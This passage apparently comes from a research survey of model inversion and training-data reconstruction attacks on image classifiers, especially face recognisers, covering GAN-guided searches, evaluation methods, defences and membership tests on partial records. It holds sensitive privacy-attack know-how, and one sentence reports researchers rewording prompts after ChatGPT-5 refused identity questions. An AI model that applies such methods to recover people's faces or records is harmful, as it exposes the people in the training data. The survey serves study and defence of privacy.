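A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other on a collection of images. The generator turns a short list of random numbers, called the code, into an image, and the discriminator scores how much an image resembles the collection. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones while the generator learns to raise its images' scores, so the generator eventually produces new images that look like they belong to the collection.

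Jia and colleagues first train a GAN on public photographs of people who do not appear in the private data. If the outsider has a damaged photograph, the generator takes it as a second input. For photographs with a blocked region, they use two discriminators, one for the whole image and one for a patch at the edge of the region, where a bad repair would show. The training also rewards the generator when different codes give images that produce different internal features in the target model. Otherwise, every code might give a face that produces the same features, and the search would have no basis for choosing among the codes.

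The second stage keeps the generator G fixed and changes only the code z:

minimise −D(G(z)) + 100 · L( f(G(z)), y ) over z

Here D is the discriminator's score, f is the target model, y is the person's name and L is the usual loss. The outsider runs the search from five random codes for 1,500 steps each and keeps the result with the lowest classifier loss.

This has the same form as the sum derived from Bayes' rule, a loss plus a weighted prior. The weight of 100 is hard to interpret, though, because a discriminator's score is not a probability and has no fixed scale. The generator imposes a stronger prior that no weight controls, because the search covers only images it can produce. The result would be a generated face even without the discriminator's term.

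Peng and colleagues show what this does to the gradient. If g is the gradient of the loss in the pixels, one step of size η in the code changes the image by approximately

−η · J Jᵀ g

where J is the table of slopes that describes how each pixel changes with each number in the code. Multiplying by J Jᵀ removes whatever part of g the generator cannot draw, which is most of the noise.

### Blurred, masked and missing photographs

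The main tests used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Jia and colleagues set aside 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people as private data and trained the target models on 90% of these photographs. The public photographs were of other people. The target models were VGG16, ResNet-152 and face.evoLVe, which was then among the best face recognisers.

They blurred some photographs, blocked out the centre of the face in others, which can leave the mouth visible, and covered others with a T-shaped mask that hides all the identifying features. In a fourth test, the outsider had only the target's name. Zhou and colleagues consider a damaged photograph of the target a stronger assumption than public data alone, and the results support this.

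The main measure was attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a separate face recogniser matches to the right person. This recogniser was trained on the same 1,000 people and a large public collection, and it correctly identified about 96% of ordinary photographs. Later researchers have questioned how reliable such recognisers are for evaluating reconstructions.

The most informative comparison is with plain inpainting, which fills in the missing part of the face with a GAN trained on the same public photographs and never uses the target model. The table gives the results for face.evoLVe, and its last column is the difference between searching with the generator and plain inpainting.

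| What the outsider has | Pixel descent | Plain inpainting | Search with the generator | Added by the target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0% | 0% | 46% | 46 points |
| Name and blurred photograph | 1% | 6% | 51% | 45 points |
| Name and photograph with T mask | 11% | 20% | 64% | 44 points |
| Name and photograph with centre mask | 12% | 34% | 82% | 48 points |

Attack accuracy rises from 46% to 82% as the outsider gets more useful photographs, but the target model's contribution stays at about 45 points. The model accounts for all of the success when the outsider has only the name, and for a little over half with the centre mask, where the outsider could have achieved the rest without the model. ResNet-152 contributed 43 to 46 points and VGG16 contributed 28 to 44.

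Adding the model to imputation had gained only 1 to 5 points on the census and hospital tables. One reason for the difference is that the public photographs showed none of the 1,000 people, while the target model had trained on about 27 photographs of each. A name helps in reconstructing a face only if one has already seen the person. An outsider could have learned the link between income and marriage from other people's census records, but to learn what someone looks like they would need another photograph of that person, and would then have little need for the model.

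The model also brought the results closer to the real photographs. The search's mean squared error, calculated from the pixel-error measure that Jia and colleagues report, was roughly 25% lower than plain inpainting's for blurred photographs, 33% lower for the T mask and 40% lower for the centre mask.

Jia and colleagues also checked whether reconstructions had the right attributes. With only the name, the face had the right sex 74% of the time, against 51% for plain inpainting. With the centre mask, the figures were 95% and 75%. The results for glasses are less reliable. Jia and colleagues say they chose attributes that about half of the people have, but inpainting with no information about the person was right about glasses 78% of the time. If half of the people wore glasses, it would have been right only about half the time.

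These results do not separate members from non-members, because Jia and colleagues did not compare photographs from the training data with new photographs of the same people. A network that had learned what someone generally looks like would help to repair both kinds, so the 45 points reflect information about the person but may reflect nothing about a particular photograph.

The method also worked outside face recognition, although it revealed less about individuals there. On chest X-rays sorted into seven classes, a separate classifier assigned 71% of the reconstructions to the right class, compared with 14% for pixel descent, which is no better than guessing. Each class was a finding that many patients share, so a reconstruction need not resemble any one patient's X-ray.

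### Public faces from a different population

When Jia and colleagues cut the public collection from 1,000 people to 100, attack accuracy fell by at most 7 points. The resemblance between the public and private photographs matters more. When they trained the generator on PubFig83, which covers 83 public figures and has more faces in sunglasses, accuracy fell from 77–81% to 48–56%. Rotating the public photographs to level the eyes and cropping out the background raised accuracy to 66–70%.

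Struppek and colleagues found a much larger drop. They ran the method, given only a name, against a network trained on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of actors. Their generator was trained on FFHQ, a set of Flickr photographs that show the whole head and the background. The method succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 88% for their own method. Their own method also became less accurate when the mismatch was severe enough. With a generator trained on faces from paintings and other art, its accuracy against one type of network fell from 94% to 75% on FaceScrub and from 83% to 37% on CelebA.

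### Predictive power and what the model adds

Jia and colleagues also proved a theorem about which models are easiest to invert. For a model f, they define the predictive power of the unknown features as

U_f = average of [ log p_f(y | x_known, x_unknown) − log p_f(y | x_known) ]

The average is over the true values of the unknown features among records with this label and these known features. The second term uses the model's probability for the label, averaged over the prior for the unknown features. So U_f is the average increase in the log-probability of the correct label when the model receives the unknown features.

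Suppose the outsider has a good prior and applies Bayes' rule with the model's probabilities. The theorem says that, of two models, the one with the higher U_f gives the outsider a distribution closer to the true one. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions that is zero when they match. The proof substitutes Bayes' rule into the divergence, and everything that does not depend on the model cancels. The same substitution gives a more useful form:

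gap(truth, guess with the model) = gap(truth, prior alone) − U_f

U_f is therefore exactly what the model adds to imputation, which is what the comparison with inpainting tries to measure.

The formula also helps to explain why faces leak more than loan records. A log-probability cannot be above zero, so U_f cannot exceed −log p_f(y | x_known). If a recogniser covers 1,000 equally common people and an outsider has no photograph, this limit is 6.9. In the example of Anna's home ownership, the lender's model gives her about a 74% chance of repaying before anyone fills in the missing feature, so the limit is 0.30. Her neighbour can therefore learn very little from the fact that she repaid, however good the model is.

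This is compatible with the link to overfitting in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, even though an overfitted model usually predicts worse on new records. That link concerned the gap between members and non-members, while predictive power raises the success of guesses about both.

Jia and colleagues tested their theorem by varying the number of training images per class and whether training used dropout or batch normalisation. Attack accuracy generally rose with predictive power. Later experiments show that test accuracy is a poor substitute for predictive power. Peng and colleagues retrained a face recogniser so that its gradients pointed more towards natural images. Its test accuracy fell from 96.5% to 93.8%, but attack accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.8%. When they pushed the retraining further, both fell.

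Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, compared 18 face recognisers, some ordinary and some trained with defences against inversion. They could predict attack accuracy almost perfectly from adversarial robustness, which is how often a network stays right after someone slightly changes the pixels to mislead it. Test accuracy added almost nothing to the prediction once they accounted for robustness. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found a weaker form of this link across more networks when they searched with a different loss and larger steps.

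This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes an ideal guesser who weighs every possible face. A real search can use only the information in the gradient. Robust networks tend to have gradients that outline the eyes, nose and mouth, and these gradients can guide a generator.

### Differentially private models

Jia and colleagues could not train a useful face recogniser with differential privacy, so they tested handwritten digits instead. They used the digits 0 to 4 as private data and 5 to 9 as public data. They blocked out the centre of each digit and trained target models at epsilons from 9.89 down to 0.10. The generator search beat plain inpainting at every epsilon, and the search sometimes did better at 0.10 than at 1.

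Jayaraman and Evans later found much the same for hospital records. Each digit has about 7,000 images, and the shape of a 3 does not depend on any one of them. The guarantee is harder to apply to faces because the training data has 27 photographs of each person, and an epsilon of 1 for one photograph weakens to 27 for all of them together. If the guarantee strongly protected the whole set, removing a person's photographs from the training data would barely change the recogniser, so it could not recognise that person.

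Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, trained face recognisers on 1,000 people from CelebA, adding the noise that differential privacy uses. An attack that uses only the predicted name succeeded 73% of the time against the ordinary network. With a little noise, the attack's success rate fell to 44% and the network's accuracy was 97.3%. With more noise, the success rate fell to 17% and accuracy to 61.7%. The epsilons ranged from about 3 million to 115 million, which is too large for the formal guarantee to be meaningful, so any protection came from the noise itself.

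### Stronger generators and the credit due to the model

Struppek and colleagues replaced the purpose-built generator with StyleGAN2, a ready-made one that can be used against many target models. The gradient of the usual loss shrinks as the probability of the right name approaches 1, so a search that begins with an unsuitable face tends to stay near it. They replaced this loss with a distance from hyperbolic geometry whose gradient remains large. They also cropped the image at random at each step, which penalises images that the network assigns to the right name only in one exact position. They dropped the discriminator's score because it pulls images towards the public collection and away from the private one.

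Putting the realism score back reduced the attack's accuracy in naming the person from 94% to 79% against one network, while the images as a whole came very slightly closer to the private photographs on a standard measure of overall resemblance.

Peng and colleagues keep the generator unchanged and reduce noise in the gradient. At each step, their method makes 50 versions of the current image by cropping, flipping or slightly rotating it, and averages their gradients. Noise tends to cancel out, while changes that suit every version remain. Adding this to Plug & Play raised attack accuracy against one network from 81.5% to 93.8% on FaceScrub and from 86.1% to 91.3% on CelebA, but the attack took about 1.6 times as long.

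As generators improve, more of the finished picture comes from them. Plug & Play produced portraits 1,024 pixels wide from networks that had trained on much smaller photographs. Its generator also drew backgrounds, although the private photographs were mostly cropped to the face. Torp and colleagues deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every training photograph before training a recogniser. Attack accuracy was still 59%, against 63% for an ordinary network that they had stopped training early so that it was about equally accurate at recognition. The skin and hair in the resulting portraits can hardly have come from the training photographs. The recogniser steered the search towards one of the many faces that the generator could draw.

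Torp and colleagues also trained networks on photographs with shuffled names, which the networks could fit only by memorising. Inversion then failed, producing images much further from the photographs in the target class than it did after ordinary training. A class of unrelated people has no common appearance for the search to find. This fits the report in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (2025) that researchers had lowered their aim to recovering one or a few representatives of each class.

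Restricting the search to realistic faces does not ensure that it finds the right one. In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied three defended networks that give high confidence to faces unlike the target person's. The search reached nearly full confidence early and stopped at somebody else's face. When the researchers softened the networks' probabilities without changing any predicted name, attack accuracy rose from below 30% to 84%, so the defended networks still contained the information the attack needed.

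An outsider can see that a search has failed when it produces pixel noise, but not when it produces a sharp portrait of the wrong person. As a partial check, Struppek and colleagues crop each finished image at random many times and keep the images whose crops still get a high probability for the name. Without this selection, their attack accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. The check tests whether the face as a whole suits the name, so the outsider still cannot tell whether a particular detail, such as eye colour, came from the target model or from the generator.

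## Re-tests of reconstructed faces in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who attack their own face recognisers have the private photographs, so unlike an outsider they can check whether a sharp reconstruction shows the right person. Most of them use another classifier for that check, which produced figures such as Jia and colleagues' 46% and Struppek and colleagues' 94%. Papers from 2025 and 2026 question what those figures mean, and whether the recovered faces depend at all on photographs that the network memorised.

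### Checking a face with another classifier

The usual test is still the one Jia and colleagues used in 2020. Researchers train an evaluation classifier on the same private photographs and names as the target model, and count a reconstruction as successful if this classifier ranks the intended name first. Such classifiers are very accurate on real photographs, but they may be less accurate on reconstructions, which are made by lowering the loss of a very similar classifier.

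Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, examined the problem with an idea from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone designs to mislead a classifier. The best-known kind is a photograph with tiny changes that make the classifier give the wrong name although a person sees no difference. A Type I adversarial example works the other way round. The image changes so much that a person would no longer recognise the subject, yet the classifier keeps its answer. Let T be the target model, O an ideal observer who is always right, x a real photograph of the person and x′ the reconstruction. The attack has a false success when

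T(x′) = T(x) and O(x′) ≠ O(x)

Type I adversarial examples are defined by the same two conditions, but a portrait of a real lookalike would also meet them, so the match is limited evidence. The more useful similarity is that inversion and Type I attacks both hold a classifier fixed and change the input until the classifier is confident. Earlier research had found that adversarial examples made for one classifier often mislead others trained on similar data for the same task, and the evaluation classifier was trained this way.

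To test this, Ho and colleagues ran reconstructions that did not show the right person through evaluation classifiers. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of ordinary photographs from FFHQ, giving each a random name from the private list. The table shows how often the classifiers returned the intended name.

| Attack and private data | Evaluation classifier | Failed reconstructions | Photographs of other people |
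|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play, FaceScrub | Inception-v3 | 89.0% | 0.9% |
| Plug & Play, FaceScrub | MaxViT | 74.0% | 0.2% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | FaceNet | 97.6% | 0.0% |

PLG-MI is another search that uses a generator. Across further attacks and networks, the rate for failed reconstructions ranged from 41% to 94%, while the rate for ordinary photographs stayed below 1%.

The ordinary photographs are a rather easy comparison, though. FaceScrub has 530 names, so a stranger's photograph paired with a random name matches about once in 530 tries by luck, whereas every reconstruction comes from a search aimed at one name. That search can produce a face that has the right jaw and hair colour but is still somebody else. The evaluation classifier has to choose one of the 530 names, so it returns the intended name for any face that resembles the target slightly more than it resembles the other 529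 people. A harder comparison would use real photographs of strangers whom the target model already mistakes for the person. Without it, the experiment cannot separate false successes that contain patterns invisible to people from those that are loose likenesses. In either case, a match from the evaluation classifier is poor evidence that the portrait shows the right person.

### The same attacks with a language model as judge

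Ho and colleagues replaced the evaluation classifier with Gemini 2.0, a language model that also accepts images. They showed it each reconstruction next to four real photographs of the target and asked whether it was the same person, with instructions to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyles and glasses. When tested on pairs of real photographs, Gemini classified as matches 94% of the pairs that showed the same person and 4% of the pairs that showed different people. ChatGPT-5 refused to answer more than three quarters of the questions until the researchers removed the wording about identity.

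They then judged 27 combinations of attack, network, defence and data again. The table shows six of them.

| Attack and target model | Private photographs | Generator's training images | Success by evaluation classifier | Success by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play, ResNet-18 | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18 | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18 | FaceScrub | Painted faces | 72.5% | 1.6% |
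| PLG-MI, VGG16 | CelebA | Other CelebA photographs | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLG-MI, VGG16 | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% |
| KEDMI, VGG16 | CelebA | FFHQ | 42.5% | 38.1% |

IF-GMI extends Plug & Play by also adjusting the generator's internal activations, and KEDMI is an older generator-based search. Gemini's figure stayed below 80% in all 27 cases. It was highest when the generator was trained on photographs of other people from the same collection, so the match between public and private photographs matters at least as much under this test as under the old one. The 1.6% for painted faces may be too low, because Gemini had no instruction to ignore painting style.

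For Plug & Play on ResNet-18, the evaluation classifier returned the intended name for 94.6% of the images in which Gemini recognised the person and for 90.1% of those in which it did not. For PLG-MI with the CelebA generator, the figures were 98.5% and 99.5%. So in these cases the evaluation classifier's answer gives almost no indication of whether Gemini recognises the person.

These results depend on Gemini being a good judge, so the researchers compared it with people. Four participants looked at each of 300 reconstructions, and the researchers kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the images that people accepted and 23% of those that people rejected. Most of its errors were wrong acceptances, so the success rates based on its answers are more likely too high than too low. The comparison leaves out the other 85 images, more than a quarter of the total, because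 participants split evenly on them.

The researchers also compared both models with human judgement and found false-positive rates of 15% for Gemini and 44% for the evaluation classifier. When they treated Gemini's answers as the truth instead, the classifier's rate was usually above 60%. The classifier is therefore unreliable by human standards too, but probably less so than the Gemini-based figures suggest.

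Judging success with Gemini instead of the evaluation classifier also changes the ranking of defences. TL-DMI starts from a network trained on public images and trains only its later layers on the private photographs. Against Plug & Play on ResNet-101, it cut the attack's success rate from 84.7% to 34.2% according to the evaluation classifier, but only from 28.7% to 25.1% according to Gemini. Most of the apparent protection came from fewer images misleading the evaluation classifier. RoLSS, which removes some of the network's shortcut connections, allowed a higher success rate than TL-DMI according to the evaluation classifier (43.5%) but a lower one according to Gemini (19.5%).

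### Stronger searches on the same networks

Smith and colleagues (October 2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that standard tests understate leakage. Researchers usually test a defence against the Plug & Play attack with the attack's published settings, even when the defence works by disrupting the gradients those settings depend on. A low success rate may then mean only that the attack's search got stuck. Zhang, Lan and colleagues had found something similar when they softened the probabilities of defended networks and the attack began to work.

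Smith and colleagues made two simple changes to the search. They increased the step size tenfold, so that the search could leave poor local minima, and replaced the loss. The slope of the usual classification loss with respect to the network's score for the intended name is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives that name, so the slope vanishes as p approaches 1. One of their replacements gives the intended name a weight of about 1.05 and all the other names slightly negative weights. The slope becomes p − 1.05, which is still −0.05 when p is 1.

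They also trained a second version of the evaluation classifier by adversarial training, using images altered to mislead the classifier. This version has to rely on patterns that survive small changes to the pixels, which tend to be visible ones such as the outline of the eyes and mouth. It correctly identified 93% of new FaceScrub photographs, against 97% for the ordinary version. The table gives results for ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub. The "adapted" columns show the highest success rate among the original search and its two modified versions.

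| Target model | Ordinary evaluation: standard search | Ordinary evaluation: adapted | Robust evaluation: standard search | Robust evaluation: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% | 76.4% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 49.4% | 65.7% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 13.1% | 33.8% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 23.2% | 65.5% |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% | 47.6% |
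| Strong adversarial training | 43.0% | 63.2% | 90.1% | 96.0% |

BiDO penalises statistical dependence between the photographs and the network's internal activations. Trap-MID plants a pattern that triggers a name, so that the search finds the pattern instead of the face. Negative label smoothing makes the network overconfident, which flattens the gradients. Under the ordinary evaluation classifier, the increases cover 12 of the 13 networks and range from a factor of 1.16 for BiDO to 6.59 for negative label smoothing. Neither change helped on the remaining network, which Torp and colleagues had designed to rely on fragile patterns.

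The increases depend on the attack. When Smith and colleagues made the same changes to IF-GMI, the success rate did not rise for 10 of the 13 networks, although it rose from 8.7% to 53.2% for negative label smoothing. The claim that standard tests understate leakage is therefore well supported for defences that interfere with the gradient. For an undefended network, the claim mostly means that Plug & Play with its old settings was not the best search available.

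### How far the two findings conflict

The two papers overlap on one case, an undefended ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub and attacked by Plug & Play with an FFHQ generator. Ho and colleagues got 86.8% with the ordinary evaluation classifier and 30.3% with Gemini. On a single set of images, Smith and colleagues got 82.3% with the ordinary classifier and 46.3% with the robust one. In both papers, the usual test overstated the attack's success against an ordinary network. The upward corrections come from changing the search and, for adversarially trained networks, the evaluation classifier. A set of reconstructed faces can contain fewer real likenesses than reported, even though a better search would have found more.

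Some of the extra successes look genuine, because they persist under the robust evaluation classifier and the distance between the reconstructed faces and the person's real photographs also shrinks. Smith and colleagues measured this distance with FaceNet, a network that turns each face into a list of numbers so that faces can be compared without choosing from a list of names. The distance fell from 0.81 to 0.71 for the undefended network and from 1.22 to 0.80 for negative label smoothing. But the robust evaluation classifier was also trained on the private photographs and has the same 530 names to choose from, so the objection about forced choice applies to it too.

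Neither group showed the adapted search's portraits to people or to a language model. Gemini's figure for the undefended ResNet-152 would stay near 30% if all the additional successes were false, and reach about 50% if it rose in the same proportion as the robust figure. Both values are well below the 97% that the adapted search scores on the usual test. The largest remaining uncertainty concerns adversarially trained networks, which Ho and colleagues did not test. For these networks, the ordinary and robust evaluations differ by 47 points on the same images.

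### Do the faces come from memorised photographs?

A likeness of the right person could still come from either of two sources. The network may have stored particular photographs, or it may have learned what the person generally looks like. To tell these apart one needs a definition of memorisation. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), whose *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* sets out a benchmark of ten reconstruction methods, use this one:

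memorisation of record i = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

A face recogniser trained on 27 photographs of each person would usually recognise the person in any one of those photographs after training on only the other 26, so the score for a typical photograph is close to zero. The score is high when the network can classify a record correctly only if it was trained on that record.

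The networks that Torp and colleagues trained on shuffled names are at the high end of this scale. Their ResNet-152 got 99.6% of the shuffled names right on its training data, but only 0.1% on new photographs. The network could only guess the shuffled name of a photograph it hadn't been trained on, so nearly every record has a memorisation score close to 1. Inversion failed on this network, with a FaceNet distance of 1.25 between a reconstruction and the nearest training photograph in the target class, against 0.77 for a normally trained network. Because this measure uses the nearest photograph, recovering just one memorised face would have given a small distance.

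This result bears on the hypothesis that there are low-loss valleys around training records. A network trained on shuffled names has a low loss at almost every training photograph and no general pattern to lead the search elsewhere, yet the search still missed the valleys. However, they were hard to find in this test because the search started with only a name, could produce only faces that the generator can draw, and preferred images that keep their name when cropped, which images in a narrow valley would not. Someone who already has half of a photograph would start much closer.

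By contrast, the networks that had never seen over 97% of the pixels could not memorise anything in them. The stronger IF-GMI attack succeeded 86% of the time on such a network, against 89% for an ordinary one of similar accuracy. Under Plug & Play, the ResNet-152 reconstructions were slightly closer to the real photographs on the FaceNet measure (0.82 against 0.85).

Torp and colleagues kept about 2.2% of the pixels in each photograph, at the same positions every time. They chose the positions by an earlier round of training that penalised each pixel it used. This leaves about 1,100 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, roughly as many as in a 33-by-33 thumbnail, and neighbouring pixels in a face are similar. The network recognised 91% of new photographs from these pixels. The experiment therefore rules out memorised detail as the source of the portraits, but the remaining pixels still carry plenty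 of information about what each person looks like.

Several theorems limit how precisely anyone can estimate the training data from a model, but only if the estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average whatever the true value is. For pixels that the network never saw, no unbiased estimate exists, which is the strongest guarantee these theorems can give. But a face generator builds in strong prior assumptions about faces, so its estimates are biased towards typical ones. The guarantee does not apply to anyone who uses a prior, and every successful inversion of a deep face recogniser described here uses one.

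Torp and colleagues also tested the theory behind several defences, that a network leaks less if its internal activations depend less on the input. The usual measure of this dependence is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is zero when two quantities are unrelated. TL-DMI cut the attack's success rate from 88% to 19%, but HSIC hardly changed (at the network's first stage it was 71.7 with and without the defence). When they retuned BiDO to lower HSIC at that stage to 2.2, the attack still succeeded 82% of the time. HSIC barely fell at the last stage, so this is evidence against using HSIC to predict reconstruction more than against the idea that the information in the activations matters.

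### Features that survive small changes

Their alternative explanation is that attack accuracy depends on whether the network relies on robust or non-robust features. Robust features are patterns that still point to the right person after small changes to the pixels, such as the shape of a nose. Non-robust features also predict the name on new photographs, but they are too faint for people to notice, and a tiny change can reverse them. If the network relies on robust features, its gradients guide the search towards a visible face, whereas non-robust features lead it towards patterns that mean nothing to a viewer. This would explain why adversarial robustness predicted attack accuracy so well across their 18 networks.

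To go beyond a correlation, they designed a training method that encourages non-robust features. Suppose the network is learning from a photograph of Anna:

1. Pick another person at random, say Ben.
2. Calculate a tiny change to the photograph that makes the current network more likely to call it Ben.
3. Train the network to call the unchanged photograph Anna and the changed one Ben.

In symbols, training minimises

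L(x, y) + λ · min over δ of L(x + δ, y′)

where x is the photograph, y is its real name, y′ is the random other name, δ is the change, which must stay within a small limit, and λ sets how much the second term counts. Ordinary adversarial training would teach the network to call the changed photograph Anna. Here the visible face is the same in both images, so the network can tell them apart only by the faint pattern.

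Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub and assigned half of them at random to this method. The rate of successful reconstruction fell from 84% to 6.5%. In their main comparison, a network trained this way recognised 93.9% of new photographs, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary one, but it was much less robust to small changes in the image. When an attacker could change each pixel by at most about 1/400 of one brightness step in an ordinary digital photograph, its accuracy fell to 12%, while an ordinary network's stayed at 96%.

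Both reconstruction rates come from an ordinary evaluation classifier. Gemini accepted only 30% of the portraits from the same attack on the same kind of undefended network, so the fall in recognisable faces probably starts from a much lower figure than 84%. The effect itself still seems solid, because in tests by Smith and colleagues a network trained this way had a reconstruction rate of only 5.8% under the adapted searches and 4.2% under robust evaluation of the standard search. Its reconstructions were also about as far from the real photographs as those from the network with shuffled names.

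This explanation is in some tension with that of Ho and colleagues. If an ordinary network leaks through visible features, it is odd that Gemini fails to recognise the person in 70% of the portraits. Both explanations could be right if a few visible features, such as hair, skin tone and face shape, are enough to single out one name among 530 but not enough to produce a likeness. In that case, the success rates that robustness predicts so well would measure how strongly the network steers the generator towards someone of the right general appearance.

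The experiments undermine the use of inversion as a measure of memorisation, because it fails on networks that have memorised everything and works on networks that could not have memorised most of the image. They give weaker support to the broader claim in the paper's title, that reducing dependence on the training data does not cause privacy. All three experiments measured one family of attacks, which target the common appearance of a class. A network could resist those attacks and still leak its training records to a method that targets the records themselves.

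### Recovering real training images from the weights

One such method already existed. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered recognisable copies of individual training images from a classifier's weights, with no labels, public photographs or generator. They used a theorem about where training ends up. It covers networks with two classes, ReLU units, no shortcut connections and no constant terms beyond the first layer. If training continues in very small steps after the network has classified every training image correctly, the weights approach a direction that satisfies

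θ = Σ λ_i · y_i · ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i)

Here θ is the list of weights, x_i is a training image, and y_i is its label, either +1 or −1. The network's output on that image, Φ(θ; x_i), is positive for one class and negative for the other. The gradient ∇_θ Φ lists how that output changes with each weight, so the trained weights are a weighted sum of one gradient per training image. The coefficients λ_i are never negative, and they are zero except for images on the margin, which the network classifies least decisively.

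The attacker knows θ and can therefore solve for the images. Haim and colleagues began with random noise, using twice as many candidate images as training images and assigning half to each class. They then adjusted the images and the coefficients together until the two sides of the equation nearly matched, penalising negative coefficients and impossible pixel values. This method searches for a set of inputs that would together account for the weights, whereas model inversion searches for a single input.

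In a demonstration with 20 training points on a circle, Haim and colleagues' method recovered all 20, while model inversion found 7. They also trained networks to separate animals from vehicles in 500 CIFAR-10 images, and odd from even in 500 handwritten digits. From these networks they recovered dozens of training images, slightly noisy but clearly the originals. Model inversion of the same networks gave noisy or blurred pictures of a typical class member.

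The conditions favoured the attack. The networks had three fully connected layers, started from unusually small weights and trained on only 500 images for a million passes. The CIFAR-10 network classified 77.6% of new images correctly. The researchers ran the attack 100 times with different settings, which produced 100,000 candidates, some of them noise. They found the good ones by comparing the candidates with the real training images, which an outsider cannot do. Refael and colleagues later proved that false training sets can fit the weights as well as the real one, and their proof applies to this method.

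Haim and colleagues trained the same architecture on different numbers of images and found that larger training sets make recovery harder. This may be because each weight supplies only one equation, while each pixel value of each training image is an unknown. The CIFAR-10 network has about 4.1 million weights and each image has 3,072 values, so 500 images give 1.5 million unknowns, and the unknowns outnumber the equations beyond about 1,300 images. A ResNet-152 has roughly 60 million weights, while the 27,000 photographs in the usual CelebA training set contain about 4 billion values at 224 by 224 pixels. Recovery may still be possible because real photographs have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels, but Haim and colleagues found it more difficult even with small convolutional networks.

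The recoverable images are those on the margin. These are the hard cases, which fits the expectation that valleys form around unusual records. A typical photograph lies well inside its class, so its coefficient is zero and it does not appear in the equation.

Of the ten methods Wen and colleagues benchmarked, this method is the only one that derives the images from a theorem about the weights. Most of the others search for inputs that a trained classifier scores highly. The clearest recoveries of individual images need more access than a published classifier gives. In one method, the attacker sees the gradients a participant sends during shared training and searches for an image that would produce them. In another, the attacker has the model from before and after an update and reconstructs the records the update added.

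## Telling from an incomplete record whether it was in the training data

Recovering whole images from a classifier's weights worked only when the training set was very small. Someone who already has part of a record can try the easier task of telling whether that record was in the training data. An ordinary membership test runs a complete record through the classifier, so it can't be used directly on a partial one. Wang and colleagues first fill in the missing features by minimising the classifier's loss, then use the completed record to judge whether the known part came from a training record.

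Their paper has two versions. The first, from August 2025, reports an AUC of around 0.6 on STL-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with 40% of the features missing. The revised abstract reports a much higher AUC, above roughly 0.75, on the same collection with 60% missing, and adds that the method also works with black-box access. In the first version's most detailed tests, the best AUC on STL-10 was 0.74, with only 20% of the features missing. The method and results below are from the first version, whose method needs the model's weights.

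### What the neighbour knows and wants to find out

Suppose Anna's neighbour knows her age, her job tenure and that she repaid, but not her income or savings, and wants to know whether the lender trained its classifier on her record. Wang and colleagues give the neighbour four things:

- the known features and the label,
- the target model's weights and the loss function used in training,
- auxiliary data from the same distribution as the training data, and
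- a shadow model trained on such data.

The method lowers the loss for a particular label, so the choice of label matters. The same known features can fit several labels, since some people with Anna's age and tenure repay and others default. Wang and colleagues assume that the neighbour knows at least one valid label.

The method gives each partial record a score, and the neighbour answers "member" if the score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the neighbour scores partial records that were not in the training data and picks a value that only a small share of them, say 10%, exceed. This share is the false-positive rate.

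Strictly, the question is whether the training data contain a record with these known values. If the known values are half the pixels of a photograph, no other photograph will match, so this is the same as asking whether that photograph was in the training data. If they are an age and a job tenure, many people may match, and the training data could contain one of them without containing Anna. Tao and Shokri (2024) had already posed the question this way in *Range Membership Inference Attacks*. They define a range, which for an incomplete record is the set of all complete records that match the known values, and ask whether it contains at least one training record.

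### From a filled gap to a score

The method of Wang and colleagues has two stages. The first fills the gap by gradient descent from zeros, moving the unknown features by −η · g at each step, where g is the gradient of the loss for those features and η is the step size. The second measures how unusual the completed record looks:

1. Average the auxiliary records with the same label to get the centre of the class. Measure the distance of each of these records from the centre, and take the median distance, m. Then take the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median gap between the individual distances and m.
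2. Measure the distance d of the completed record from the centre and compute its deviation, δ = |d − m| / MAD.
3. Fill the gap again with the shadow model in place of the target model and repeat step 2, which gives δ_shadow. The score is δ_shadow / δ.

Suppose records of repaying borrowers typically lie at a distance of 10 from their centre, with a MAD of 2. If Anna's completed record is at a distance of 13, its deviation is 1.5. If the shadow model, which was not trained on her record, completes it at a distance of 16, the deviation is 3 and the score is 3 / 1.5 = 2. The score is a ratio because some people's known features look unusual whichever model fills in the missing ones.

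Wang and colleagues expect the target model to remember members, so the search should fill a member's missing features with values that look ordinary. For a non-member, they expect the search to end somewhere unlike real data. Because the score uses an absolute value, it also counts a completed record as deviating when the record is unusually close to the centre. If the record's distance is almost exactly m, δ is close to zero and the score becomes very large, for members and non-members alike.

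### What the experiments found

The researchers used three image collections and one table:

- CIFAR-10,
- Fashion-MNIST, which has small grey pictures of clothes,
- the labelled part of STL-10, and
- Epsilon, a table of simulated physical measurements with 2,000 numerical features and two classes.

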